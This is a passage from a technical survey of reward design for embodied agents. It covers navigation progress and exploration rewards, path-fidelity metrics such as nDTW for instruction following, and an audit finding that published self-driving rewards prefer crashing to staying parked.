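$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) + [d_t \le 1\text{ m}]\,(\alpha_{t-1} - \alpha_t) - 0.01.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the angle in radians between the agent's current view and the goal view, and the bracket equals 1 when the agent is within 1 m of the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent receives a reward of 5 for stopping within 1 m of the goal, and another 5 if its view is also within 25 degrees of the goal view.

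Al-Halah and colleagues also tested training with a new picture for each goal location, taken in a random direction each time, instead of one fixed picture. The table gives their results in Gibson as percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Success rate | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance reward | 22.6 | 18.0 |
| With the view reward | 24.4 | 17.3 |
| With varied pictures | 22.0 | 18.8 |
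| With both | 29.2 | 21.6 |

The view reward alone made little difference, and most of the gain came from combining it with varied pictures. This seems plausible, because an agent that always gets the same picture for a location can learn the location and ignore the picture. With varied pictures, the agent has more reason to use what it learns from the view reward.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward in *Think before Go*, but they argue that its distance term is "purely local" and doesn't explicitly penalize redundant movement, so agents are prone to short oscillations and backtracking.

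The distance term doesn't reward oscillation, though. With 30-degree turns, stepping forward, turning around, stepping back and turning around again takes 14 actions. The progress cancels out and the agent loses 0.14. That loss is small compared with a success reward of 10, so the claim is fair if it means only that wandering is lightly penalized.

The angle term is a more likely cause. As printed, it rewards turning towards the goal view inside the 1 m circle but doesn't penalize turning away outside it. Suppose the goal picture faces north and the agent is 0.9 m north of the goal, facing south. Turning to face north earns π, or about 3.14. The agent can then step out of the circle, turn south with no penalty other than the step penalties, and step back in. This cycle of 14 actions earns 3.00 in total, and the agent can repeat it. At γ = 0.99, repeating the cycle forever returns 22.2, compared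 with 12.4 for turning once and stopping.

Li and colleagues' trained agent reached the goal in 93% of episodes with this reward, so it evidently didn't use the loop often. The agent may never have found the loop during training, or the code may differ from the printed formula. Treating the angle as π everywhere outside the circle would remove the net gain in reward from looping.

Li and colleagues added two penalties, one for distance travelled and one for returning to a 0.25 m cell that the agent had already visited. They report these results in Gibson, in percent:

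| Added penalty | Success rate | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.36 | 66.21 |
| Revisits only | 91.62 | 70.62 |
| Distance travelled only | 91.43 | 68.13 |
| Both | 94.00 | 71.15 |

The two penalties together shortened paths without reducing success, but the experiment doesn't show that the distance term caused the wandering, because every row keeps that term. The results also don't include oscillation counts, and a penalty for distance travelled should raise SPL whatever makes the paths long. The agent may also wander because it lacks information. When Li and colleagues removed the vision-language model that plans the agent's next few moves, SPL fell from 66.21% to 63.53% with no change to the reward.

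Even the form of the revisit penalty is unclear. The main text describes a counter that only goes up, but the appendix formula switches between 0 and 0.02, which would add the penalty back to the reward when the agent next enters a new cell. A direct test would change only the distance term and count how often the agents reverse direction.

Li and colleagues switched the penalties on only after the agent had learned to make steady progress. They warn that applying such penalties from the start of training can make doing nothing attractive, as large step penalties do in point-goal navigation.

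### Rewarding exploration

Ye and colleagues dropped the progress reward and rewarded exploration. They divided each building into cells 2.5 m across and gave the agent

$$r_{\text{explore}} = 0.25 \times \frac{0.995^{\,t}}{v}$$

at step $t$, where $v$ is the number of steps it had spent in its current cell. Finding the object earned 2.5 and each step cost only 0.0001. The factor $0.995^t$ makes exploration less valuable as the episode goes on, so that the agent eventually gives priority to the object.

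It may not do so soon enough. Suppose the agent is next to the target, on the edge of a new cell, and γ is 0.99. Spending 20 steps in the cell before stopping reduces the value of the success reward by 0.46. At step 50 the agent would earn 0.66 from exploring the cell, so it should explore before stopping. At step 200 it would earn only 0.31, so it should stop at once. The gain and the loss are equal at about step 120.

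The trained agents often wandered around a goal for some time before stopping. In some failures, an agent saw the object, approached it and then passed it. Ye and colleagues suspected that such an agent tracks the time and uses what is left to collect more exploration rewards. They could decode the elapsed time from the network's memory, though imprecisely.

To separate exploring from finishing the task, they gave the network a second policy, which they call *tethered*. For the first 100 million training steps, the agent acted on the policy trained with the exploration reward, while the second policy learned from the same experience using only the success reward. The agent then acted on the second policy for the last 25 million steps.

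On the validation episodes, this raised SPL from 7.6% to 9.8% but lowered success from 30.8% to 26.6%. The agent wasted less time near the goal, but it also explored less and often gave up early. Switching a single policy to the success reward did worse, with 23.1% success and 8.4% SPL. The exploration reward therefore caused some of the delay, but the agent still needed the searching behavior it encouraged.

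On the challenge's test episodes, the best of these agents reached 24.5% success, compared with 6.2% for the agent rewarded for approaching the object. Not all of this gain came from the reward, because Ye and colleagues also added prediction tasks and an input showing how much of the image the target fills. Removing that input from one of their agents cut its success from 34.4% to 20.3% in validation.

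Ye and colleagues found that their agents rarely turned in a circle to look for promising directions, as a person might. They attribute this to the reward for visiting new cells, and suggest that a reward for seeing new areas might help.

Other exploration rewards depend on surprise. In a common form of *curiosity*, a second network predicts the agent's next observation, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse. The agent stops earning reward for a corridor once the network has learned it, but it can keep earning reward from random events because they never become predictable. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*. If a television shows one of 30 pictures at random after each button press, even a perfect model has an average surprise of ln 30, or about 3.4, per press.

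*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested whether a television would distract agents in a simulated maze by giving them an action to change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to collect the maze's own reward consistently.

One of the two methods in that test measures surprise only in features of the scene that the agent can affect. This should make it ignore random noise, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the method fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then change the picture. An early alternative rewarded decreases in prediction error, which random pictures can't provide for long. Counting visits has reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but it is impractical where almost every image is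 new. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that a newer method, BYOL-Hindsight, explored the whole of a small maze despite randomly moving blocks.

Ye and colleagues' reward avoids the problem because it depends on the agent's exact position, which the simulator provides, so a television in the living room does not increase the reward.

### Learning to search from people

A designer can also show the agent how to search, but an algorithm that is given the object's location will never demonstrate one. In the two-room example, shortest-path demonstrations go straight to the study in 40% of episodes and to the dining room in 60%. None of them includes looking into an empty room and turning back, so an agent that copies them has no example to follow when it chooses the wrong room.

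Al-Halah and colleagues' results fit this account. An image-goal agent that learned to copy the best action on the shortest path succeeded in 9.9% of episodes, while the agent trained on the distance reward succeeded in 22.6%.

*Habitat-Web* (2022) collected 80,000 demonstrations of people searching for objects in simulated buildings and trained an agent to imitate them. The agent learned efficient search behaviour without anyone writing a reward for it. *Habitat-Web* also collected 12,000 demonstrations of people finding an object and moving it somewhere else. Agents trained on 9,500 of these succeeded in about 18% of episodes with new combinations of object and location, while agents trained by reinforcement learning had a 0% success rate.

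*PIRLNav* (2023) combined the two approaches by training an agent to imitate 77,000 human demonstrations and then improving it with reinforcement learning. The agent found objects in 65% of episodes, 5% better than the previous best result. The study also compared human demonstrations with shortest paths and with demonstrations from a program that heads for the edges of explored space. Human demonstrations gave better results both before and after reinforcement learning, even when agents imitating each kind had the same success rate on the training episodes. Human demonstrations therefore seem to contain something useful that training success doesn't measure and systematic exploration doesn't provide.

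Both projects train agents to copy people's actions without trying to infer the reward behind them. The reward still matters in the second stage of *PIRLNav*, but reinforcement learning added less as the number of demonstrations grew and imitation alone succeeded more often. The largest remaining sources of error were incorrect labels in the dataset, failure to move between floors and failure to recognise the right object.

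## Following instructions when only the endpoint is rewarded

A robot looking for a chair may take any route to it, but spoken directions often specify a route. Suppose someone tells a robot, "Go past the sofa, then through the kitchen, and stop at the desk." The sofa, kitchen, and desk are 4 m, 8 m, and 12 m along this route, but a hallway leads from the start to the desk in only 8 m. If the robot takes the hallway, it reaches the desk without following the directions.

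The progress reward is 8 on both routes, because the robot starts 8 m from the desk and finishes at it. Any success bonus is also the same. The hallway route takes 16 fewer forward steps, so discounting and Habitat's step penalty both favour it. Its SPL is 1.0, compared with 0.67 for the requested route.

An endpoint reward still gives the robot an indirect incentive to follow directions. The robot doesn't receive the desk's coordinates, so following the words may be its best way of finding the desk. The incentive weakens if the robot can guess the endpoint some other way, such as from the last few words of the instruction or from layouts common in its training buildings.

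### How Room-to-Room hid the problem

Room-to-Room (R2R) is a widely used dataset of written directions through scanned buildings, in which the agent moves between fixed viewpoints. Each route has three instructions, which average 29 words. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Stay on the Path* that all of R2R's reference routes are shortest paths. An agent that heads straight for the goal therefore matches the reference route even if it ignores everything the instruction mentions along the way.

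To separate the two behaviours, Jain and colleagues built Room-for-Room (R4R) from the same data. They paired R2R routes in which the second starts close to where the first ends, then joined the routes by the shortest connecting path and combined their instructions. Two routes with three instructions each give nine combinations, so the training set grew from 14,039 to 233,613 examples. In the unseen validation buildings, the R4R route averages 20.2 m and the direct path to its goal 10.1 m. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) drops the shortest-path assumption when testing on R4R, noting that these routes break it.

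The joined routes can be odd. In one, the agent goes out an exit door to wait, then has to turn around and enter a bedroom.

### Scoring the route

Jain and colleagues also proposed a score for how much of the reference route $R$ an agent's path $P$ covers:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \exp\left(-\frac{d(r, P)}{d_{th}}\right)$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of points on the reference route, $d(r, P)$ is the distance from a reference point to the nearest point the agent visited, and $d_{th}$ is the success radius, usually 3 m. In the example, the hallway path includes the start and the desk, which contribute 1 each. The sofa and the kitchen are each 4 m from the nearest visited point and contribute 0.26 each, so the path coverage is 0.63.

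Their full metric, *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS), multiplies this coverage by a length factor. Covering 0.63 of a 12 m route should take about 7.6 m of travel, and the robot's 8 m is close to that, so the length factor is 0.95 and CLS is 0.60. In one of their examples, a path straight to the goal scores 1.0 on SPL and 0.23 on CLS, while a path that keeps close to the instructed route scores 0.17 on SPL and 0.87 on CLS.

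Path coverage ignores order. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, give the example of a robot that has to pick up the newspaper at the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that visits the bedroom first covers the same places and gets the same CLS, but it has no newspaper to deliver. They therefore adapted *dynamic time warping*, a method from speech processing that pairs up the points of two sequences in order. The start must pair with the start and the end with the end, every point needs at least one partner, and the method picks the pairing $W$ with the smallest total distance. *Normalized dynamic time warping* (nDTW) turns that total into a score between 0 and 1:

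$$\text{nDTW}(R, Q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\min_{W} \sum_{(i,j) \in W} d(r_i, q_j)}{|R| \cdot d_{th}}\right)$$

Suppose the start, sofa, kitchen and desk are the four points of the reference route $R$, and $Q$ is the robot's path. If the robot visits the same four points, every distance is zero and nDTW is 1. If it passes 1 m from the sofa and 1 m from the kitchen's centre, the total distance is 2 m and nDTW is exp(−2/12), or about 0.85.

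The hallway path has three points: the start, the middle of the hallway and the desk. The pairing with the smallest total distance matches the sofa with the start (4 m apart) and the kitchen with the middle of the hallway (8 m apart). The two paths have the same start and end points, so the total is 12 m and nDTW is exp(−12/12), or 0.37. For the newspaper errand, if the three stops are 4 m from one another, a robot that visits them in the wrong order still gets a CLS of 1.0, but its nDTW is 0.51.

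A variant called SDTW equals nDTW when the episode succeeds and 0 otherwise. To check the scores, Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to rank simulated paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if it had been told to follow a given reference path. Leaving out ties, nDTW agreed with the human ranking better than CLS did in 162 sets of paths and worse in 46. SDTW agreed better than SPL did in 219 sets and worse in 17.

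### Endpoint and fidelity rewards compared

Jain and colleagues trained two agents. One received a reward for progress towards the goal, plus 1 for success. The other received no reward until the end of the episode, when it got 1 for success plus its CLS. On R2R the two performed similarly, with success rates of 41.1% and 40.8% in unseen buildings. On R4R they differed much more. The next table gives the R4R results in percent, including tests in which the agents received only the last five tokens (roughly words) of the instruction, or no instruction.

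| Instruction in the test | Endpoint reward, success | Endpoint reward, CLS | Fidelity reward, success | Fidelity reward, CLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 28.6 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Last five tokens | 23.4 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| None | 19.0 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 23.0 |

Cutting the instruction to its last five tokens left the endpoint agent's CLS unchanged, which suggests that the agent made little use of the rest of the route description. Its success rate fell, however, so it was using some of the missing words to find the goal.

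The endpoint agent seems to have wandered until it found something that looked like the endpoint, and the reward did little to discourage this. It travelled 32.5 m on average, farther than the reference route and more than three times the direct distance, so shortcuts like the hallway aren't the main cause of its low CLS. Its score was slightly below the 22.3 of an agent that moves at random.

Ilharco and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own implementation and different rewards. Their endpoint agent received a reward equal to its progress in metres, plus 1 for a success or minus 1 for a failure. Their fidelity agent received the increase in nDTW after each move. If it stopped within 3 m of the goal, it also received $1 - d/3$, where $d$ is its remaining distance in metres.

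Without discounting, the changes in nDTW add up to the final score minus the initial one, much as potential-based shaping rewards telescope. But the final score isn't reset to zero when the episode ends, so this reward can change which route is best, as its designers intended. In the desk example, a robot that has not yet moved has an nDTW of 0.19, so the requested route earns 0.81 for fidelity and the hallway earns 0.18. Both routes also earn 1 for stopping at the desk.

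The table shows their results in unseen buildings as percentages. SED, or *success weighted by edit distance*, gives a successful agent more credit when fewer of its moves differ from the reference moves.

| Metric | R2R, random | R2R, endpoint | R2R, fidelity | R4R, random | R4R, endpoint | R4R, fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 5.1 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
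| SPL | 3.3 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 2.2 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| SED | 5.8 | 31.9 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| CLS | 29.0 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| nDTW | 27.9 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 18.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| SDTW | 3.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |

The fidelity reward raised nDTW by about four points on both datasets and left the success rate almost unchanged. It raised CLS on R4R by only 2 points, compared with 14 in the earlier experiment. Most of that difference comes from the endpoint agent, which scored 33.4 here and 20.4 before, so the earlier gap was largely due to a weak baseline. Both experiments also removed the progress reward from the fidelity agents, so neither isolates the effect of the fidelity term.

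The largest gap on R4R is in SPL, 15.0 against 21.4. Ilharco and colleagues attribute it to the fidelity agent's paths being closer in length to the reference routes, and warn against reading it as evidence that the agent followed those routes. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the endpoint agent had the higher SPL, 10.2 to 7.7, although its CLS was far lower.

Dividing SDTW by the success rate gives the average nDTW of successful episodes. On R4R, this average rose from 0.40 to 0.44 with the fidelity reward. Even when the agent trained with that reward reached the goal, its route typically scored little better than the hallway path in the example.

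### A reward for every step closer

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *VLN BERT*, trained an R2R agent built on BERT, a pre-trained language network that they adapted to carry a memory from step to step. The agent received a reward of 1 for any move that brought it closer to the goal and −1 for any other move, regardless of distance. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, but the text makes the intention clear.) It received 2 for stopping within 3 m of the goal and −2 for stopping elsewhere.

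Hong and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to take a longer or even cyclic path to maximise this reward. For example, it could make one 3 m hop away from the goal, losing 1, and return in three 1 m hops, gaining 3. Each cycle would earn 2 even though the agent ends up where it began. A progress reward measured in metres would total zero over the cycle.

Their remedy added the increase in nDTW at each step, and twice the final nDTW for a successful stop. It also added a penalty for coming within 1 m of the goal and then leaving. They tested these additions with two sets of pre-trained weights, OSCAR and PREVALENT, in unseen buildings:

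| Starting weights | Reward | Path length (m) | Success rate (%) | SPL (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSCAR | Progress only | 12.62 | 58.32 | 52.48 |
| OSCAR | With fidelity terms | 11.86 | 58.71 | 53.41 |
| PREVALENT | Progress only | 12.89 | 62.15 | 55.65 |
| PREVALENT | With fidelity terms | 12.01 | 62.75 | 56.84 |

Paths became 6 to 7% shorter. Success rose by about half a point on roughly 2,300 instructions, which could easily be chance. The ablation doesn't show whether the agent followed instructions more faithfully, because it includes no fidelity metric and uses only R2R, where a shorter path tends to be closer to the reference path.

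### Rewards in recent navigators

Many recent instruction-following agents are large vision-language models trained first to imitate demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same instruction and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. The usual tests are R2R-CE and RxR-CE, where "CE" means the agent moves through continuous space. RxR instructions average 120 words and often describe routes that are not the shortest, so researchers can use RxR-CE to test fidelity to the instructions without joining unrelated routes.

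Ye, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ETP-R1*, use a different reward for each test:

$$R_{\text{R2R-CE}} = [d < 1.5] + \text{SPL} - d/6$$

$$R_{\text{RxR-CE}} = \text{nDTW} + \text{SDTW} + \text{gSPL} - d/6$$

Here $d$ is the agent's final distance from the goal in metres, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent stops within 1.5 m of the goal. gSPL is SPL calculated with the length of the reference route instead of that of the shortest path. The paper explains that ordinary SPL would encourage the agent to take shortcuts on RxR-CE instead of following the instructions.

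Other papers reward only the outcome. *ActiveVLN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the agent for stopping within 3 m of the goal. (The printed formula gives the largest reward at the edge of that circle, which is presumably a misprint.) *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The next table shows several of these rewards for the desk example, calculated without discounting or step penalties for a robot that stops exactly at the desk.

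| Reward | Sofa and kitchen | Hallway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress + 1 for success | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Success + CLS | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| nDTW gain + closeness to the goal | 1.81 | 1.18 |
| *SimpleVLN*, success only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *ETP-R1*, R2R-CE formula | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| *ETP-R1*, RxR-CE formula | 3.00 | 1.74 |

The R2R-CE formula gives the hallway a higher reward than the reference route. This does no harm on R2R-CE, where the reference route is always the shortest, but it would be the wrong reward for a robot given directions like those in the example. In the RxR-CE formula, both routes have a gSPL of 1 because the hallway is not longer than the reference route. This removes the incentive to take a shortcut, and the nDTW terms penalize taking one.

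Other designs reward more than success. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) adds SPL to the reward once the agent can reach the goal, explicitly to find shorter paths. *SeeNav-Agent* (2025) rewards individual steps, on the grounds that rewarding only the outcome is inefficient on long routes. *VLN-R1* (2025) gives partial credit to outputs that don't match the demonstration exactly.

Researchers do test fidelity on RxR-CE, usually with nDTW, but it is rarely the main metric. *SimpleVLN* uses success rate as its primary metric, and its comparison table has no nDTW column for R2R-CE. Several competing methods have no nDTW score for RxR-CE either.

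The available scores give mixed evidence on whether a fidelity reward is necessary. With the nDTW terms in its reward, *ETP-R1* improved from 63.8 to 65.3 on nDTW and from 58.3% to 59.9% on success. The average nDTW of its successful episodes hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.84. There is no run without the fidelity terms, and the reinforcement-learning stage also used instructions not used in the previous stage.

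The reward in *SimpleVLN* has no fidelity term, yet nDTW rose too. On RxR-CE, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 63.4% to 75.1% and its nDTW from 66.5 to 71.5. For Qwen3.5, also with 4 billion parameters, success rose from 65.6% to 79.2% and nDTW from 67.8 to 80.3.

Some of this gain must come from fewer failures, because failed paths usually stray far from the route. Before reinforcement learning, *ETP-R1* averaged an nDTW of 0.83 on successes and 0.37 on failures. If those averages also held for *SimpleVLN*, the higher success rate alone would account for the whole nDTW gain with Qwen3-VL and about half of it with Qwen3.5. This estimate is rough because the two systems are quite different, but it suggests that an endpoint reward need not make a well-trained instruction follower abandon the route, probably because the agent still needs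 the directions to find the goal.

### The reference route is also a proxy

With a fidelity reward, one recorded route counts as the right answer. Jain and colleagues require that, under a good metric, no other path score as high as the reference, which they call a "golden standard".

Suppose the robot in the example passes the sofa, finds the kitchen door locked, turns back and reaches the desk through the hallway. Its nDTW, measured on the original floor plan, is 0.37. A robot that takes the hallway from the start also scores 0.37, as does one that stops at the sofa and gives up. SDTW, or a bonus for reaching the desk, would distinguish the robot that gave up from the other two, but neither would distinguish the robot that took a detour because the door was locked from the one that ignored the instruction.

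Whether the detour is acceptable depends on why the person mentioned the kitchen. If the kitchen route was just the easiest to describe, the hallway is fine. If the person wanted to keep the robot out of the hallway, the robot should have stopped and asked. Jain and colleagues defend fidelity with cases like the second, such as a search-and-rescue robot whose direct path crosses an area at greater risk of collapse. The human rankings don't show whether the detour was acceptable, because the raters were told that the robot had instructions to take the reference path, but not why.

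Distance to the reference is also an imperfect measure of how well a robot follows instructions. Ilharco and colleagues allow straight-line distance in some applications, though they recommend walkable distance where obstacles matter. With straight-line distance, a robot could walk down a passage on the other side of the kitchen wall and score 0.85 without entering the kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues object that rewards based on expert routes keep agents from discovering other plausible ones. Their own training still depends partly on the expert, because it stops an attempt and counts it as a failure once it is twice as long as the expert's path. *SimpleVLN* also rewards any route that succeeds, and compares this with an SPL-style reward. The plain success reward did better, with success rates of 70.1% against 68.9% on R2R-CE and 71.0% against 67.7% on RxR-CE, and an nDTW of 68.4 against 67.3.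 This is evidence against basing the reward on path length, but it doesn't show how the same agent would have done with an nDTW reward.

A designer could instead reward the robot for reaching the named places in order and let it choose its path between them. That would penalize the hallway shortcut but not passing the sofa on the other side. The robot that found the kitchen locked would still lose reward, because the instruction doesn't include the reason for going there.

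## What published driving rewards prefer

A self-driving car needs a reward that weighs arriving against many other outcomes, such as collisions, broken traffic laws and passenger discomfort. A designer can check part of that weighing before training by adding up the reward for a few possible drives. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Most of the rewards they could test give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

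### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at top robotics or machine-learning venues, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues that specialise in driving. They picked ten of these 19, arbitrarily by their own account, and tried to reconstruct each paper's reward formula, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

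Only one of the ten papers described all of this thoroughly. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors, and some gaps remained. One author didn't know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted.

They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
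| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, without a guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
| Preference order | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 fail |
| Risk tolerance | A higher return for driving than for parking, at a crash rate people would reject | 9 of 9 fail |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits of the trained agent that raise its return | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
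| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until the agent performed well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or task | 9 of 10 |

### Rewards for how to drive

The shaping check tests whether a reward measures outcomes or gives hints about good driving. Among the 13 rewards that clearly give hints, some add reward for passing other vehicles, and others penalize the car for leaving the centre of its lane or not steering straight. It is usually easy to think of a situation where the hint is wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

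A reward term for a real outcome can also conflict with safety. Penalizing fuel use discourages the car from accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the weights are right, because the designer does care about fuel, and a correctly weighted collision penalty would far outweigh the fuel penalty. Nobody cares about lane changes that way, so a car gains nothing of value by giving up something else to avoid them.

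Potential-based shaping is harmless under the conditions of its theorem, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely came with such a guarantee or with a separate statement of the true reward. Two of the eight papers acknowledged using shaping, and only one discussed its drawbacks.

Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgment. For example, one reward encourages the car to keep to the right-hand lane when that lane is free, which is legally required in some US states and only a habit in others.

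### A crash compared with a parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car to a certain collision. They tested nine of the ten rewards, because the other came from a task in which collisions were impossible. The table gives the estimated undiscounted returns.

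| Task or system | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving through crowds (LeTS-Drive) | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA driving benchmark | 0.00002 × damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving (CIRL) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
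| Highway driving | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving at suggested speeds | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Car-racing video game | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For LeTS-Drive, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the speed term. Including it gives −2,342, the value that the paper's later results require.)

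Only the first two rewards favour the parked car. The standards of a public road don't apply to the racing game.

Six of the other seven reward functions give the car a reward at every step for its speed, its progress or matching a suggested speed. A drive that covers half the route therefore receives about half the reward of a full trip, and the collision penalty is too small to cancel this. In the function with suggested speeds, the crash penalty equals the reward for one time step of 0.1 seconds. In the CARLA reward, the penalty for total damage is 0.00002, which the car offsets by moving 0.02 mm towards its destination. That penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger before parking had the higher return.

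These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths. Knox and colleagues expect their qualitative results to hold under other reasonable assumptions, but the reward with a motion planner may be an exception. It penalizes the difference between the car's speed and a desired speed, which the agent sets itself. They assumed that the desired speed stays at 60 km/h while the car is parked. If the agent instead lowered it almost to zero, a parked car would lose very little for being slow and would keep earning reward for its distance from other vehicles, up to about 2,290 in total. That is more than a successful trip earns, so the reward would fail in the opposite direction, by favoring staying parked over completing the trip.

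### How often a car may crash

The two rewards that pass this test may still accept far too much risk. Suppose that a trip ends in a crash with probability $q$ and otherwise succeeds. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{success}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

which gives

$$q = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

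This is the *indifference point*. At any lower crash probability, driving has the higher return.

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These returns rank the outcomes correctly, but driving has a lower expected return than staying parked only if more than one trip in six (10/60) ends in a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, more than staying parked, although most people would refuse to ride in it.

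The intersection reward can be worked out in full. It subtracts 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and so returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that doesn't move until the 20-second limit loses 0.01 on each of 100 steps and returns −1. The indifference point is therefore

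$$q = \frac{0.8 - (-1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165.$$

At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 0.02 km long and the crash happens halfway through one, so the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02, or about 0.11 km, per crash.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers travel per police-reported crash. Their lowest benchmark is a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash risk they put at 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. LeTS-Drive has the most cautious of the nine rewards, but its indifference point of 1.02 km per collision still allows a crash rate about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's. These figures imply that the teenager drives about 2,000 km per crash and that the intersection reward allows roughly 18,000 times the teenager's crash rate.

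The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor collisions that a simulator would count, and because turning across traffic is more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving. Still, these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 18,000.

With nothing else changed, the intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to match the drunk teenager. The time limit also affects the indifference point. In the same paper, the limit is 60 seconds at intersections where the view is blocked, so a car that never moves gets a return of −3. If the other returns stay the same, the indifference point rises to 35%. A longer limit gives the car more time to wait for a safe gap, but it also lowers the return for never going, which makes a risky crossing relatively more attractive.

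Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because an untrained agent crashes constantly. With a penalty of 180,000 per crash, it may learn never to move, as some indoor robots did with much smaller penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the collision penalty from a small value to its true value during training. Knox adds that some learning algorithms clip large rewards, so a designer who sets a huge penalty should check that the algorithm applies it in full.

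Nearly all the papers trained with discounting, which these calculations leave out. For the intersection reward, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the indifference point from 16.5% to about 13%, a small change because the trip is short. On longer drives, discounting can remove almost all of a later crash's effect on the return. With steps of 0.1 seconds, Knox calculates that a reward keeps only a tenth of its value after 23 seconds at a factor of 0.99, and after 2.2 seconds at 0.9, the factor that CIRL used. For tasks that end, such as a drive to a destination, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the task specification and treating the algorithm's discount factor as a separate setting.

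### Loopholes and omissions

A loophole in a reward shows up as bad behaviour that the trained agent keeps repeating. To test whether the reward is responsible, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the observed drive, then estimating the return of the same drive changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the second estimate is lower, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

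No bias found in the driving papers is as blatant as the bicycle that rode in circles. A mild case comes from a racing game, where one reward subtracts the car's distance from the centre line from the cosine of its angle to the track, then multiplies the result by its speed. If that distance is in metres, a car pointing straight down the track but half a metre off centre earns half as much per step as one in the middle at the same speed. A fast driver uses the full width of the track in bends, but the trained car kept to the centre, and the paper that introduced the reward lists this among the reasons why the car's driving wasn't optimal. That paper also tested a reward that penalizes the car only when it is more than half the road's width from the centre.

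The lack of worse loopholes may be due more to how people design rewards than to how good the rewards are. Designers who tune a reward by trial and error would notice a car driving in circles and change the formula before publishing it.

Omissions are harder to notice. A reward that leaves out passenger comfort does not penalize hard braking. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine driving papers whose rewards have no comfort term. Rewards can also have redundant terms. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues would remove repairs from the collision penalty and leave it to cover harm to people and other property.

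### What a failed check leaves open

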